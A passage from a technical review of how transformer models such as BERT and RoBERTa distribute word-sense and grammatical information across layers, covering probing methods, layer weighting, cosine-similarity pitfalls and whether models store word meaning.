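In RoBERTa-base, the ordinary comparison showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. The conditional score showed that only the part already available in layer 0 declined, while the part that came from context remained deep into the network. With conditioning, the layers differed less on grammatical relations, and the trends for named entities and sentiment did not change.

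The RoBERTa results appear only as curves, but there are figures for the two upper layers of ELMo, an older model. On coarse part of speech, these layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits in the ordinary comparison and 0.22 and 0.20 bits in the conditional one. The gap between them shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of it came from information already in layer 0.

The study didn't test word senses. The correction should matter little for disambiguation, because the candidate senses share a word form. It should matter more for supersenses, where many words have only one possible answer. But named entities are the closest of the five properties to supersenses, and the correction changed nothing for them, so the part-of-speech result may not apply to supersenses.

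### Learned layer weights

Another way to locate information is to give a probe all the layers at once and see how it weights them. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on the mixture

h = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector from layer ℓ, the weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training sets the weights together with the probe. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), then summarises them. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 10, 11 and 12 give 11.1.

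Tenney and colleagues preferred this to testing single layers because information about a word may be spread over several layers, and higher layers may discard some of it. They also trained a second series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the probe before it, and recorded how much each added layer raised the score. Aoyama and Schneider use the formula that summarizes these gains to calculate their "expected layer" for masked words. Kunz and Kuhlmann's *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* also measures gains over the previous layer instead of looking for the highest score.

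On many of the eight tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that the probe can classify most examples in the early layers using simple cues, while the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layer that still improves the score. In one of their harder examples, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe labelled "toronto" as a place in the lower layers of BERT-base and as an organisation, the sports team, in the higher layers. Because most test examples are easy, a few such cases barely change the average score.

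For two of the more semantic tasks, the relations between nouns and the properties of semantic roles (such as whether a participant acts deliberately), the weights were nearly equal at every layer. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, the same as putting all the weight on layer 12. Testing each layer separately would distinguish the two cases, and with equal weights the best score might well come from layer 20.

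The weights are hard to interpret for other reasons too. A layer whose vectors are twice as long contributes twice as much at the same weight. If two neighbouring layers hold the same information, training can divide the weight between them in any proportion with little effect on the score. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that the weights come from the training data alone, so they don't show which layers matter on new text.

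The study is best known for finding that BERT handles grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked how well each measure follows that order. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight tasks. They also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because these are only ranks and the step from layer 1 to 2 needn't equal the step from 11 to 12. The same objection applies to the centre of mass in *Where meaning lives*.

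Niu and colleagues then trained a probe that can weight the layers differently for each sentence. On the task of detecting two swapped words, the highest-weighted layer varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers for one random starting point and 0.78 for another. The earlier single-layer results they reviewed also make it hard to identify an exact best layer. On a test of verb tense, for example, BERT-base's layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

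### When one number dominates the similarity

Cosine similarity needs no training, so it avoids the problems of probes, but it has a serious one of its own. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector reflect the sense of "bank" and the third reflects only its position in the sentence:

- A, a river use: (3, 1, 20)
- B, another river use: (3, 1, 5)
- C, a financial use: (1, 3, 20)

A should be closer to B than to C. With all three numbers, it isn't:

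| Numbers compared | A and B, same sense | A and C, different senses |
|---|---|---|
| First two only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| All three, minus the mean | −0.91 | 0.96 |
| All three, standardised | 0.58 | −0.33 |

The third number is so large that it decides the result. The last two rows assume that across many words the three numbers have means of 2, 2 and 10 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10. Subtracting the means doesn't help, because the third number still varies far more than the others. Standardising also divides each number by its standard deviation,

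z = (x − μ) / σ

and this restores the right order.

Ethayarajh's correction, which subtracts the average similarity of random words, would fail here too. It lowers 0.92 and 0.99 by the same amount, so the wrong pair still scores higher. The correction can make average similarities comparable between layers, but it doesn't change how pairs rank within a layer.

Real models have such dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension:

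cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They computed each dimension's average term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Then they removed the three largest contributors of the 768 and checked how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining dimensions could explain. These are some of the results for the twelve-layer models:

| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Variance explained without the top three |
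|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 | 0.154 | 54% | 85% |
| BERT, 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 34% |
| BERT, 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 22% |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, 1 | 0.442 | 85% | 26% |
| RoBERTa, 6 | 0.679 | 75% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 30% |

At BERT's layer 11, how similar two tokens look depends almost entirely on three of the numbers in their vectors. In practice it depends on one, since removing only the largest has about the same effect as removing all three. This dependence mostly worsens with depth in BERT, which puts the upper layers at a disadvantage. In RoBERTa it is already severe at layer 1.

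The dimensions that dominate the similarities have little to do with meaning. They often took extreme values for full stops or for the first token of the input. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and found that the dominant ones generally weren't those that mattered most for the models' word predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

The most extreme case was XLNet, where one dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity at layer 11. This may be why the sum of XLNet-base's last four layers did so badly at open sense matching. Repeating that test with standardised vectors would show whether this is the reason.

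### Do the corrections change the ranking?

For word similarity, adjusting the vectors before comparing them can change which layer looks best. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. They tried four adjustments: standardising, subtracting the mean, removing the mean and the seven main directions of variation, and replacing each number by its rank within the vector. Standardising worked best. It improved the results everywhere except in BERT's early layers, and afterwards the later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle ones.

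This weakens the case for using lower layers to compare words. Bommasani and colleagues found the upper layers much worse with the same kind of averaging, and a few dimensions seem to account for a good part of the difference. The results don't establish that layer 12 is the best choice after standardising, because they are averages over four sets of ratings and the paper shows them only as curves.

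The effect looks smaller for word senses. In the Word-in-Context test, correcting for anisotropy moved BERT-large's best layer by only one, though it moved Llama 2's by up to seven. Nearest-centroid disambiguation is partly protected because averaging many uses evens out random effects of position in the centroid, though not in the new word's vector. A standardised version of the SemCor test would show whether BERT's small drop at layer 12 is real.

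Later studies disagree on how much anisotropy matters. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) reports mixed results from studies that tried to reduce it in BERT. One proposed explanation is that the vectors can be well spread within small regions of the space even when the space as a whole is lopsided. The amount of anisotropy measured also depends on which words a study samples. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that random words are too similar in both BERT and Llama, but that among words of the same sentence, BERT's late layers generally had the lowest similarity of all the models and layers it compared.

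Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern language models and traced them to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words. Most of these dimensions weren't outliers in earlier layers, so anyone who removes or rescales outlier dimensions should work out the correction separately for each layer.

*Perturbation* (2026) measures sense distinctions without comparing vectors. It alters the model to predict a nonsense word, "glam", in place of one use of a word, then measures how much the change affects other uses. For the senses of "square" in ModernBERT-large, this method scored 0.94 and cosine similarity in the last layer scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect separation. The model evidently distinguishes these senses better than the last layer's cosine similarities suggest. This comparison can't show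 whether an earlier layer would have closed the gap.

Even two measures of the same kind of meaning can favour different layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) tested BERT on detecting words whose meaning has changed over time. For English, a measure based on distances between uses did best with layers 2, 4, 5 and 8, and one based on clusters of uses did best with layers 4, 5, 6 and 11. These scored highest among all combinations of up to four layers, so luck probably had some effect on the ranking.

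### Word pieces and labelling schemes

When the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the pieces' vectors, while Li and Subramani used the vector of the last piece. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that BERT's best layer for word similarity depends on whether the words are split. Pairs in which both words are split also had higher similarity scores on average than other pairs, so a score that is high for whole words may be ordinary for split ones. A test set with many rare words, which are split more often, can therefore have a different best layer from one with common words, for reasons unrelated to the words' meanings.

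The choice of labels also affects which layer looks best. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) uses three sets of labels for semantic roles (who did what to whom) on the same English sentences. PropBank's numbered roles are closely tied to grammar, while VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. The English data had 5 PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles.

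One study trained probes to predict PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet semantic roles from weighted mixtures of multilingual BERT's layers, with separate weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the probes for all three schemes relied mostly on the layers that were also used for grammatical relations. For the verb, the PropBank probe used those layers too, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower ones, where the word's identity is easiest to recover.

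This seems to depend more on what information a probe needs to predict the labels than on how many labels there are. German PropBank has only 10 roles, yet its probes behaved like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its annotators had started from FrameNet labels and kept the numbering consistent within each frame, so the verb's group helps to predict the role.

### What a claim about a best layer must report

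A reader needs to know the exact model, whether layer 0 is the input embedding, whether the target word was visible, what text surrounded it and how the researcher combined word pieces. The labels and the list of candidates belong in the description too. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, warn that each of these choices can silently determine the result. Their own tool compares the uses of a word such as "current" in physics, economics and geography with the silhouette coefficient,

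s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a use's average distance to others in its own field and b its average distance to the nearest other field. If a physics use has distances of 0.2 to physics, 0.3 to economics and 0.6 to geography, the score is 0.33 with all three fields together. Against geography alone it is 0.67. They therefore compare two fields at a time and show every layer. But they use plain cosine distance, on the grounds that it ignores the length of the vectors, and that does nothing about a single dominant dimension. Results with and without standardising should appear side by side.

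A report of probe results should give the type of probe, the raw score, the control score and the score from layer 0 alone. The ranking of layers can change depending on which of these scores are compared.

Scores for all the layers are more informative than the top score alone, but they need a measure of uncertainty. Researchers can compare two layers tested on the same words by counting the words that only one layer gets right. Suppose that, out of 10,000 words, only layer 11 is right on 340 and only layer 10 is right on 300. Layer 11 leads by 40 words, or 0.4 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is √(340 + 300) ≈ 25 words, so a lead of this size could easily arise by chance. If the method trains a probe, its random starting point adds further variation. If researchers pick a layer for its score, they have to compute the final score on other data.

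## Choosing one layer or combining several

Users of frozen vectors can combine several layers by adding their vectors, averaging them or joining them end to end. In BERT, this usually improves only slightly on the last layer. In some related models the improvement is large, and a combination is also a safer choice than the one layer that did best on a validation set.

### The comparison in the BERT paper

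In their 2018 test of named entity recognition with frozen BERT-base vectors, Devlin and colleagues also tried weighted sums of layers. One attraction of frozen vectors is cost, because the large model processes the text only once and the later experiments are cheap. These are the F1 scores on the development data:

| Vectors | F1 |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 91.0 |
| Layer 12 (the last) | 94.9 |
| All 12 layers, weighted sum | 95.5 |
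| Layer 11 | 95.6 |
| Layers 9 to 12, weighted sum | 95.9 |
| Layers 9 to 12, joined end to end | 96.1 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 96.4 |

The last layer was the worst choice apart from layer 0, but it scored only 1.2 points below the best combination. A weighted sum of all twelve layers could closely match a sum of the last four by giving the other eight almost no weight, so its slightly lower score is probably due to noise or overfitting.

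These scores are only weak evidence about word meaning, because the task does not require identifying which sense an ordinary word such as "bank" has in a sentence.

### Adding up the last four layers

Researchers who built sense vectors from BERT also used the last four layers, but added them up instead of joining them. The first version of the LMMS sense vectors used this sum in 2019, and Loureiro and colleagues note that two competing sets, SensEmBERT and ARES, used it too. In BERT-base, adding the four layers keeps the vector at 768 numbers, while joining them produces 3,072.

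The two methods give different similarities. Suppose one word has the vectors a₁ and a₂ at two layers and another word has b₁ and b₂. Their dot products are:

joined: a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂

summed: a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁

When the vectors from two layers are added, the similarity between two words also includes comparisons between one word's vector from one layer and the other word's vector from the other layer. This probably does little harm when the layers are neighbours, because each layer only modifies the vector it receives.

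The sum works well enough for telling senses apart in BERT. On the standard disambiguation benchmark, BERT-large scored 74.0 with the sum, 73.9 with layer 23 and 73.3 with the last layer. But XLNet-large, which was trained on a different task, scored 65.7 with the sum, lower than with the last layer (66.2) or the one before it (70.4).

### Weights based on validation scores

*LMMS Reloaded* replaces the fixed sum with a "sense profile", a weighted sum of all the layers in which better layers count for more. Loureiro and colleagues first score each layer separately on validation data. If s(ℓ) is the score of layer ℓ, as a fraction of 1, its weight is

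w(ℓ) = exp(s(ℓ)/t) / Σₖ exp(s(k)/t)

where the sum runs over all layers. The temperature t controls how strongly the weights favour the best layers. For two layers that score 0.75 and 0.72, the ratio of the weights is exp(0.03/t). At a temperature of 0.005 this is e⁶, so the better layer weighs about 400 times as much. At 0.1 it is e^0.3, or about 1.35.

In the disambiguation test, BERT-large's layers 22 and 23 each score about 0.75, and its last layer scores 0.72. With a temperature of 0.005, layers 22 and 23 together get about 91% of the total weight, and the last layer gets 0.1%. With a temperature of 0.1, layers 22 and 23 together would get 13%, and the last layer would get 5%.

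Loureiro and colleagues tried five temperatures and recommend 0.005 for disambiguation and 0.1 for open sense matching. These are some of the F1 scores on the benchmark, with the validated layer in brackets:

| Task and model | Last layer | Last four summed | Best layer on validation data | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation, BERT-large | 73.3 | 74.0 | 73.9 (23) | 74.2 |
| Disambiguation, RoBERTa-large | 71.2 | 74.1 | 66.3 (15) | 74.7 |
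| Disambiguation, XLNet-large | 66.2 | 65.7 | 57.5 (8) | 73.8 |
| Disambiguation, ALBERT-xxlarge | 69.4 | 73.9 | 74.8 (7) | 75.1 |
| Open matching, BERT-large | 53.9 | 52.5 | 58.9 (11) | 60.0 |
| Open matching, RoBERTa-large | 56.3 | 57.9 | 60.6 (8) | 61.2 |

On disambiguation with BERT-large, the weighted sum scored less than one point higher than the last layer, where a score near 74 has a standard error of about 0.5. The choice matters much more for open matching, where the weighted sum beat every conventional choice in all 14 models.

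Open matching hardly needs the validation scores, though. At a temperature of 1, the weights are almost equal, yet the result on the validation data was within 0.3 points of the recommended setting for 13 of the 14 models. A plain average of all the layers would probably do about as well. For disambiguation, BERT-large scored 3.8 points lower with near-equal weights than with its best layer alone, because near-equal weights give the weak lower layers almost as much influence as the others.

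The weights also have to suit the task. When Loureiro and colleagues used the open matching weights with BERT-large on the Word-in-Context benchmark, which compares two uses of the same word, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Using the disambiguation weights for open matching reduced the share of words whose right sense was among the five nearest from 86.7% to 73.6%.

Across four models and five tasks, the recommended weights performed at least as well as the plain sum of the last four layers in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was RoBERTa-large on Word-in-Context, where the plain sum scored 3.3 points higher.

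### The risk of trusting one validated layer

RoBERTa-large's layer 15 scored 74.9 on the validation data but 66.3 on the benchmark, so the last layer would have been a better choice.

Some loss is normal when a researcher picks the highest of several similar scores, because random error has usually raised that score. Suppose twelve layers are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest score will be about 0.65 points too high on average. Real layers make many of the same mistakes, so the effect should be even smaller, and it can't explain a drop of 8.6 points.

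A change in the data could explain layer 15's poor result, since the layer may have worked badly with the centroids filled in for senses without labelled examples. But the weighted sum used centroids filled in by the same method, and it scored 74.7 at a temperature of 0.002, which puts more than half the weight on layers 14, 15, 16 and 18. It would be odd for layer 15 to do so badly alone and so well when combined with nearby layers.

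XLNet-large's results are another reason to doubt the single-layer benchmark scores. Its layer 8 scored 57.5 when choosing only among a word's own senses. Its layer 7 scored 59.0 when searching the whole vocabulary, a harder task, so its disambiguation score must be at least that high. Yet on the validation data, the two layers' disambiguation scores were within about a point of each other. It therefore seems quite possible that some of the single-layer benchmark runs contain errors, which makes the size of RoBERTa's drop uncertain.

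The weighted sum is still the more cautious choice, because a small change in validation scores shifts its weights only slightly but can change which single layer scores best. It also needs no more labelled data than picking one layer does.

### Keeping only part of each layer

A weighted sum gives every dimension in a layer the same weight, although some may have little to do with word senses. Choi (2023), in *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection*, trained a mask that keeps 128 of the 768 dimensions at each layer of a frozen, cased BERT-base.

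The mask learns from sets of three uses of a word. The first two, z₀ and z₁, have the same sense, and the third, z₂, has a different one. The loss is

max(cos(z₀, z₂) − cos(z₀, z₁), 0)

so it is zero once the two uses with the same sense are at least as similar as the two with different senses. With similarities of 0.7 for the different senses and 0.5 for the same sense, the loss is 0.2.

To decide whether two uses of a word share a sense, Choi computed their cosine similarity separately at each of the twelve layers and gave the results to a linear classifier. The baseline used the sum of the last four layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

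| Test set | Last four summed | Twelve separate similarities | Same, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-in-Context | 65.1 | 66.7 | not tested |
| CoarseWSD-20 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| SemCor | 75.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |

Keeping the layers separate helped on all three datasets, and the mask helped further on the two where Choi could train one. Word-in-Context doesn't label the senses, so it can't supply the sets of three needed for training. The largest gain was on CoarseWSD-20, which has only 20 different words. The mask was trained on other sentences with those same words, so it may have learned some distinctions specific to them. On SemCor, which has a much larger vocabulary, the total gain was 2.3 points. For uncased BERT-base, which started from a better baseline, Choi reports that masking made only a marginal difference.

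In one trained classifier, the last layer had the largest weight, 5.2, while layers 1, 2, 7 and 8 had negative weights. Choi interprets the negative weights as a rejection of those four layers. But similarities at neighbouring layers rise and fall together, so a negative weight at layer 7 beside a positive one at layer 6 may mean that the classifier uses the difference between the two. Layer 7 also does well on its own in the nearest-centroid tests, so it probably contributes something.

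### Whole sentences

Much of the recent advice to avoid the last layer comes from work on whole texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and reranking texts. The models included BERT and the left-to-right models Pythia and Llama 3. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

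They also looked for signs of a good layer that need no labelled data. One is prompt entropy, which measures how widely the token vectors of a text spread out. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the tokens, and pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0 for four tokens with identical vectors and log 4, or about 1.39, for four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. S and related measures changed sharply across the middle layers of Pythia but stayed fairly stable in BERT, so they are less useful for choosing a BERT layer.

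Skean (2025), in a talk on *Layer by Layer*, advised users to test the layers between 20% and 70% of a model's depth for their own task. In BERT-large, those are layers 5 to 16. This range includes layer 11, the best for open sense matching, but excludes layers 22 and 23, the best for telling a word's senses apart.

Even for whole texts, the middle layers aren't always best. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance in newer models usually peaked in the last few layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that in three left-to-right models, the second-to-last layer was best or very close to it for judging sentence similarity. These studies agree with Skean and colleagues only that the very last layer is often a poor choice.

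Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, combined layers instead. Their method first picks the layer from which a linear regression best predicts the labels, with a bonus for vectors that spread evenly over many directions. It then adds layers one at a time, favouring those that explain what the chosen ones can't, and joins the selected vectors end to end. These are the average accuracies on seven text classification tasks with frozen models:

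| Layers used | BERT-large | ModernBERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Last four | 70.1 | 56.3 |
| Four selected layers | 73.3 | 64.9 |

Taking layers from different depths may matter more than selecting them carefully. On two of the tasks, four random layers of ModernBERT scored 77.5 and 93.9, compared with 78.5 and 94.5 for the selected four and 63.4 and 79.2 for the last four. The random result could be partly luck, since three random layers did worse than two. Still, the last four layers of a model have much in common, so combining them adds less information than combining four layers that are less alike. Nobody seems to have tried this selection method on word senses.

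### When fine-tuning makes the choice matter less

Fine-tuning adapts the last layer to the task, so using other layers should help less. Batra and colleagues measured this effect in an image model, DINOv2, on seven image datasets. Three selected layers beat the last layer by an average of 4.6 points when the model was frozen, but by only 2.0 points when the whole model was fine-tuned.

Teglia and colleagues built a small disambiguation model from the first seven layers of DeBERTa-v3. They paired each sentence with the gloss of every candidate sense and trained the model to judge whether the gloss fits the marked word. After fine-tuning, the full model did equally well, so stopping at layer 7 saved training time but didn't improve accuracy. They didn't try cutting the model at other layers, and layer 5 or 6 might have done just as well. The classifier uses the vector of the special token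 at the start of the input, whereas the earlier test on the frozen model ranked layers by the vector of the target word.

The small model's score of 79.5 was good, but Loureiro and colleagues list 82.0 for ConSeC, a fine-tuned system from 2021. Navigli (2026) reports in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that the leading closed chat models now match such specialised systems, though they still often get a word's less common senses wrong.

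Fine-tuning doesn't always fix the last layer's weakness. After Rep and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 to judge how similar two sentences are, its last layers were still clearly worse than its middle ones. This result may differ from the gloss model's because Rep and colleagues compared one vector per sentence, while the gloss model processes the sentence and the gloss together and has a trained classifier on top.

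Models trained specifically to produce embeddings are a similar case. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) examines text-and-image models trained to take the overall vector from the final layer. It keeps that vector fixed and varies only the layer that supplies the more detailed token vectors. In one model the scores differed by less than 0.8 points from layer 4 to layer 28, and in another the final layer was best by more than 2.5 points.

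## Whether these models are stores of word meaning

People who take a word's vector from layer 9, or from a mixture of layers, often call that vector the word's meaning. They could mean that the model's input embeddings contain an entry for each word, as a dictionary does. They could mean that the layers assemble a meaning from the word form and its context. Or the phrase could be shorthand for the weaker claim that the vectors record patterns of use that correlate with meaning but aren't meanings.

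The input embeddings hold a lot of information about meaning, but they don't list senses as a dictionary does. The view that the models assemble a word's meaning from its context fits the results on word senses well, although "store" is then a misleading word. The weaker claim, that the models capture only patterns of use, best explains their mistakes. Whether such patterns could ever amount to meaning is partly a philosophical question, so we can't settle it by comparing layer scores.

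### Looking for a dictionary at layer 0

The natural place for a model to store word meanings is its table of input embeddings. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 vectors in RoBERTa-base's table into 200 clusters, then read through the clusters.

They set aside 74 clusters that contained only symbols and word fragments or were tiny groups for particular words. Of the other 126, they listed 67 whose words clearly shared a theme of meaning. One contained "smell", "scent" and "aroma", and others contained words for clothing, body parts or family relations. Some clusters grouped words by form instead, such as a capital letter, a part of speech or the ending "-ing".

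The count of 67 depends on the researchers' judgement, and some of the themes are loose. They labelled one cluster "commerce", but its most central words are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which share the ending "-tion" more than a topic. Another cluster contains the names of politicians. Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that Obama and Putin both being politicians is arguably a fact about the world and not part of what their names mean.

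Their second study relied less on judgement. It used published ratings of words for five properties and checked whether the ratings in each cluster differed from those in the vocabulary as a whole. One cluster contains negative words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". Of its 340 words with a rating for pleasantness, 79% fall in the lowest three of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words. If a cluster has m rated words, with Cᵢ of them in band i, and pᵢ is that band's share of all rated words, the probability of drawing exactly these counts at random is

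P = m! / (C₁! C₂! ... C₈!) · Πᵢ pᵢ^Cᵢ

For this cluster, the natural logarithm of P is about −355. Grindrod and Grindrod compared each cluster with 100,000 random sets of the same size. They called a cluster sensitive to a property if fewer than 1 in 20,000 random sets would score as low.

| Property | Sensitive clusters, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
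| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Iconicity (the word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle") | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property. At that threshold, 1,000 comparisons should produce fewer than one false positive, so chance isn't the main concern. Grindrod and Grindrod discount three of the results because the clusters had so few rated words, and they doubt the iconicity results. They also accept that a cluster may be sensitive to a related property instead of the one they tested.

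They do argue that grammar and word endings alone couldn't produce such results. This seems too confident in the case of concreteness, because adverbs in "-ly" and nouns in "-tion" are mostly abstract, so a cluster formed purely by ending could well pass the test. Comparing each cluster with random words of the same part of speech would be a fairer check.

Still, the embedding table clearly contains information about meaning. "Smell" and "aroma" share no ending, and layer 0 of BERT came close to the best layer at matching human ratings of word similarity.

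Unlike a dictionary, which separates the senses of "rock", the table has one vector for all of them. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, found that this vector's nearest neighbours in BERT include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" but also "metal", "pop" and "punk". Many rarer words have no entry because the tokeniser splits them into pieces. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that these pieces are often poor building blocks for meaning, since the usual algorithms choose them without regard to linguistic structure.

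### Could placeholders do the job?

RoBERTa's input embeddings evidently contain more than the rival view allows, which is that they are only placeholders and the layers above supply everything to do with meaning. But the model might not need this extra information.

Grindrod and Grindrod mention, as one reason to take the view seriously, that each word has only 768 numbers in the table while the layers have tens of millions of weights. The comparison is a little unfair because the whole table has 38.6 million numbers, against roughly 85 million weights in the twelve layers.

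A more direct test is to train a model with real placeholders. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, did this with left-to-right models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion weights. Each of the 49,152 tokens got its own number in binary as a 16-digit code, repeated 128 times to fill the 2,048 positions of the input vector. Token 5, for example, has the code 1010000000000000, with the smallest digit first. Training never changes these codes. Four models used variants of this scheme, and a fifth learned its embeddings in the usual way. The scores are percentages:

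| Test | Learned embeddings | Fixed codes, four models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely continuation) | 57.8 | 51.4 to 53.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.7 | 70.5 to 71.5 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 47.7 | 42.3 to 44.5 |

Learned embeddings help, but a model can learn a good deal of language without them. Bochkov trained each of these models only once. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) was a smaller study with three runs per design. In it, the fixed codes did slightly better than learned embeddings, with a perplexity of 2.36 against 2.44 (lower is better).

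These models still had one table of learned word vectors, in the prediction head. The experiments therefore show that information about individual words needn't enter at the input, but not that a model can do without any such table. In BERT and RoBERTa, the input and the head share a table, which also complicates the clustering result. Training the head to predict words should pull together the vectors of words that fit the same contexts, so "smell" and "aroma" could end up close even if layer 1 made no use of their similarity.

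Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, makes the boldest case that input embeddings are placeholders, calling them "structural primitives". In that study, a model with fixed vectors made from pictures of the characters scored 22.3% on the exam benchmark MMLU, while its counterpart with learned embeddings scored 11.4%. But random guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so neither score is evidence of understanding.

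### How much does context fix?

Philosophers of language have a similar dispute about people. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" then seems true to someone matching the plant to a room, and false to a botanist trying to identify it. Contextualists hold that what nearly every word contributes to a sentence varies with context in this way. Semantic minimalists reply that the sentence still has a literal meaning, built from fixed word meanings, even when speakers use it to convey something else. Meaning eliminativists deny that words have fixed meanings at all. They hold that a listener works out each use afresh from general knowledge and memories of earlier uses.

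A model whose input embeddings were pure placeholders would fit eliminativism, the view that words have no standing meanings. Grindrod argues that actual transformers lie between minimalism and the more radical forms of contextualism. The input embedding is a standing meaning, as minimalists propose, but attention almost always modifies it when the word appears in a sentence.

The stronger evidence that input embeddings store word meaning is which words have similar embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "horse", for example, include "cattle", "cow" and "sheep". Another part of the argument is that input embeddings have the same format as the vectors in later layers, so they are the right sort of thing to be meanings. This isn't enough on its own, because Bochkov's binary codes also have the same length as the later vectors but contain nothing about meaning.

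Grindrod also assumes that language models interpret sentences successfully, so the argument describes how a transformer organises meaning, if it contains any. The argument shows that a system could combine standing meanings with unlimited context effects, but not that people do.

### Assembling a meaning is not the same as storing it

The layer results fit this middle position. In BERT-base, word form is easiest to extract near the input, and the senses of a word are easiest to tell apart at layers 8 to 11. If no layer is best for everything, it isn't obvious where in the model the meaning would be stored.

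BERT has no layer 10 vector for "bank" until someone feeds in a sentence, because only the weights persist between sentences. Hewitt and colleagues show formally that a layer vector is a deterministic function of the input text. BERT can produce a vector for "bank" in a sentence that nobody has written before, just as a pocket calculator can display 391 for 17 × 23 without having had 391 in its memory. The weights store a procedure, and the input embedding is the only part of it with a separate entry for the word. Asking which layer stores the sense therefore amounts to asking at which layer a particular method can extract it most easily.

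The assembly may not be gradual either. If context steadily replaced word form, context should become easier to extract as word form became harder. In newer language models, Rizwan and colleagues found that both were hard to extract around the middle layers. Those layers may encode the information in a form that their measures don't detect.

A researcher may also be able to read out information that the model does not use. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that decoding a stimulus from brain activity shows that the information is present, while calling the activity a representation adds the claim that other parts of the brain read it. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes between information that is merely present, information in a usable format and information that the system uses. For language models, *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses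 the philosopher Harding's criterion that a model represents something only if it uses that information for its task.

A researcher might read the river sense of "bank" from its vector at layer 12, BERT's last layer, but there the information can affect only the word prediction at that position. At layer 6, it could still change predictions elsewhere in the sentence. The sense could therefore be easier to read at a layer where it has less effect on the model's predictions.

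*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes could read and what affected the model's answer in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors at the objects' positions for others changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

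Elazar and colleagues also found, in experiments on BERT, that probe scores are a poor guide to which information the model uses, but they tested grammar and names, not word senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. To test word senses directly in this way, a researcher could copy the layer 6 vector for "bank" from a river sentence into a sentence about money, then check whether the prediction for a masked word elsewhere in that sentence shifts from "cash" to "boat". There is strong evidence that BERT's vectors distinguish senses, but without such a test there is much less evidence that BERT uses the distinction.

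### Coach, bus and bicycle

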